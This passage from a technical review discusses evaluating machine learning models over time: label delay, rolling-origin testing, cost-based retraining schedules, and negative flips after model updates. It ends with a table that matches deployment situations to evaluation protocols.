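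Newer unlabelled data do not easily make up for late labels. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models the current unlabelled data and labels from d steps earlier. Accuracy fell markedly when the delay was long. Leading methods for learning from the unlabelled data did no better than training on the late labels alone. A simpler method, training more often on stored labelled examples that resembled the newest unlabelled ones, worked better. This should help most when the inputs change. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, old examples that look similar may have the wrong labels.

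### Testing from several cut-offs

Forecasters call the cut-off date the forecast origin. Fixed-origin evaluation uses one origin, while rolling-origin evaluation moves it forward and repeats the test. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that with a single series, one origin gives only one forecast for each distance ahead. The errors may then reflect something peculiar to those dates, and may be a poor guide to how accurately the model would forecast, for example, Christmas sales.

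*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compares two ways of testing air pollution forecasts. On a single split, XGBoost beat persistence, which repeats the last observed value, at all seven forecast horizons. When the forecasts started from a new origin each month, XGBoost no longer beat persistence at every horizon, and SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, beat XGBoost at all seven. SARIMA's advantage over persistence was tiny one step ahead (a skill score of 0.027, where 0 means no improvement) and largest six steps ahead (0.203).

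SARIMA's parameters stayed fixed in that test, although the model took in new observations as they arrived. Moving the forecast origin therefore does not always mean retraining, and testers need to say whether they retrained the model. According to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), the test design also depends on the size of the test set, the horizon, the step between origins, and whether the training window keeps a fixed length or grows.

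Counting origins can overstate the amount of evidence. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) used 48 origins a week apart and forecast the next 30 days for 38 houses, which makes 54,720 forecasts per method. But neighbouring windows share 23 of their 30 days, and the 359-day test period fits only 11 non-overlapping windows. Every origin was also a Sunday, so every next-day forecast was for a Monday. A step of eight days instead of seven would have covered every day of the week.

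The same approach works for a model that its owner will never update. The tester trains a separate model at each of several cut-offs and tests each over the same number of years, so that the worst-period scores are comparable. Testing five models over five years each, for example, shows the owner how much the result depends on the installation date.

Repeated training can take a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues estimate that testing from every possible date takes up to T times as much computation as a single random split, where T is the number of periods. They suggest training on a sample of the data to save time, though this makes the results noisier. Testers can also use fewer cut-offs, as long as they choose them before seeing the scores.

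### Equal resources and complete dates

A comparison of maintenance procedures is fair only if each has the same data, labels and computing power. Two reasonable ways to equalize computing are to give each procedure the same total over the whole test or the same amount for each model in use. These can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for the language models that Li and colleagues compared with periodic retraining. An owner with a fixed yearly budget needs the comparison with equal totals. For labels, the most useful result is a curve of accuracy against the number of labels, because owners can find the accuracy at their own budget.

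Testers should report the dates of everything that went into a model: the training examples, the labels, the data used to choose settings, and any pretrained network, which is easy to overlook. In Wild-Time's train-once test on HuffPost, the training headlines end in 2015 and the test years run from 2016 to 2018, but the model started from DistilBERT, a language model released in 2019. DistilBERT may already have learned about people and events from the test years. The test still shows the effect of fine-tuning on old headlines, but a developer couldn't have built this model at the end of 2015.

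### When an update is worth its cost

The most accurate schedule isn't always the best one, because retraining takes computing, labels and staff time. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up both kinds of cost:

Total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of misclassifying every case in one period. With α = 0.1, one retraining costs as much as misclassifying 10% of a period's cases.

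The table compares several ways of deciding when to retrain on the Electricity data, using averages over ten trials. The best schedule in hindsight requires knowing all future accuracies, so no one could follow it.

| Way of deciding | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |
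| Regol and colleagues' method | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Alarm that detects change (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |

The alarm doesn't depend on the cost of retraining, so it went off equally often in both settings. When retraining was expensive, the alarm led to the highest accuracy of the three but also the highest total cost. A tester who reported only accuracy would have recommended it. These figures compare schedules and don't show good electricity forecasting, since even 83% is below the no-change rule's score on the full dataset.

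Regol and colleagues' method predicts the missing entries of the accuracy table from the earlier ones, and retrains when doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. Across a range of α values, it had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets. On the flight delays dataset, an earlier method called CARA was slightly better.

Regol and colleagues object that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult. In the example, an owner who made that assumption would attribute the whole 12-point drop to staleness, when part of it came from greater difficulty. The owner would then expect retraining to recover twice as much accuracy as it could.

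A simple model gives a feel for the best interval. Suppose staleness costs a fraction d of accuracy for every period since the last retraining, starting from zero in the first period of use. If the owner retrains every m periods, the average cost per period is

α/m + d(m − 1)/2

which is lowest when m is about √(2α/d). With d = 0.02, the best interval is about three periods for α = 0.1 and nine or ten for α = 0.9. Retraining that costs nine times as much should thus happen about a third as often. The formula assumes a steady decline, so it is no help with a sudden change such as the loss of the cancer code.

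For such changes, Katz has a rule based on probability. The owner retrains if

probability that the data have changed > cost of retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model

In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model costs $500 a day. If the owner is certain that the data have changed, retraining pays for itself if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. If the owner thinks there is only a 20% chance that the data have changed, the expected loss is $100 a day, and the break-even point is ten days. Katz offers worked examples rather than test results, so it is still unclear how well owners can estimate these probabilities.

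Label delay makes the decision harder because errors become visible late. Katz describes a travel company whose model assumes that 60% of customers have booked by 30 days before arrival. If people start booking later and the true share drops to 40%, the model forecasts 100 customers from 60 early bookings when the correct number is 150. The company learns the final number only a month later, but it can see the change in booking times much sooner.

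Frequent retraining isn't always necessary. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten methods on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series, mostly from online sellers. The schedules ranged from retraining with every new observation to never retraining. Less frequent retraining kept accuracy about the same and used less computing. In the malware and hospital tests, by contrast, models without updates did clearly worse. One possible reason is that sales models usually take recent sales as inputs, so they can follow a rise or fall in demand without retraining, while a malware detector whose only input is the app being classified gets no information about recent changes in other apps.

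### Correct predictions that an update breaks

An update can raise accuracy and still get some cases wrong that the old model got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls these cases "negative flips" and the reverse "positive flips". The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips.

Suppose updating a model raises its accuracy on the same 1,000 cases from 80% to 84%. The update may have fixed 40 cases and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 60. From the two accuracies alone, we know only that the number of broken cases is between 0 and 160, since the new model makes 160 errors in total. To find the actual number, the tester has to keep both models' predictions for each case.

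Errors that an update introduces matter most when people or other software have adapted to the old model. A doctor who has learned which of the old model's warnings to trust may be misled by a new model that is better on average but fails on different patients.

Large language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives examples from multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming in which a newer version fails where the older one succeeded, even when the newer version is clearly better overall. None of the warning signs it examined, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's output, worked everywhere. An owner therefore needs to run both versions on a fixed set of important cases with known answers before switching.

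*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two common ways to reduce negative flips during training: combining several models, and distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the old model's outputs. Some methods also cap the share of negative flips. But preserving old behaviour can slow new learning. When developers add new classes to an image classifier, protecting its decisions on the old classes can leave it worse at the new ones. To address this, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* has the classifier also learn from a separate model trained on all the classes.

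Some flips are not caused by newer data, since two models trained on the same data with different random seeds also disagree on some cases. The number of flips between two such models is a baseline, and only flips beyond it are evidence that the new data changed the model's behaviour.

### Recommended designs

The table matches common situations to a test and a score. Several rows can apply to the same model.

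| Situation | Protocol | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The owner installs a model once and can't update it | Train-once from several cut-offs, each followed for the model's planned lifetime | Average accuracy and the accuracy in every period, for each cut-off |
| The owner updates on a fixed schedule and labels arrive quickly | Updated, with a horizon equal to the update interval | Average accuracy, counting each period once |
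| Labels arrive late | Updated, with a horizon equal to the interval plus the delay | Average and lowest accuracy over the periods in which each model would be in use |
| Updates may be late or stop | Updated, with a horizon longer than the planned interval | Accuracy at each staleness |
| Accuracy must never fall below a set level | Whichever protocol matches actual use | Lowest single score, and a lower confidence bound for every period |
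| Labels are expensive | Updated, with the same label budget for every method | Accuracy against number of labels |
| Retraining is expensive and its timing is flexible | A simulation of the retraining rule from several starting dates | Total cost of errors and retraining, for several values of α |
| The model learns from each example in a stream | Test-then-train, with a gap as long as the label delay | Running and recent accuracy, next to the no-change rule |
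| Users depend on consistent predictions | Old and new versions tested on the same cases | Change in accuracy and share of negative flips |
| The owner wants to know why accuracy fell | Old and fresh models with equal training data, tested on the same later period | Points lost to difficulty and to staleness |
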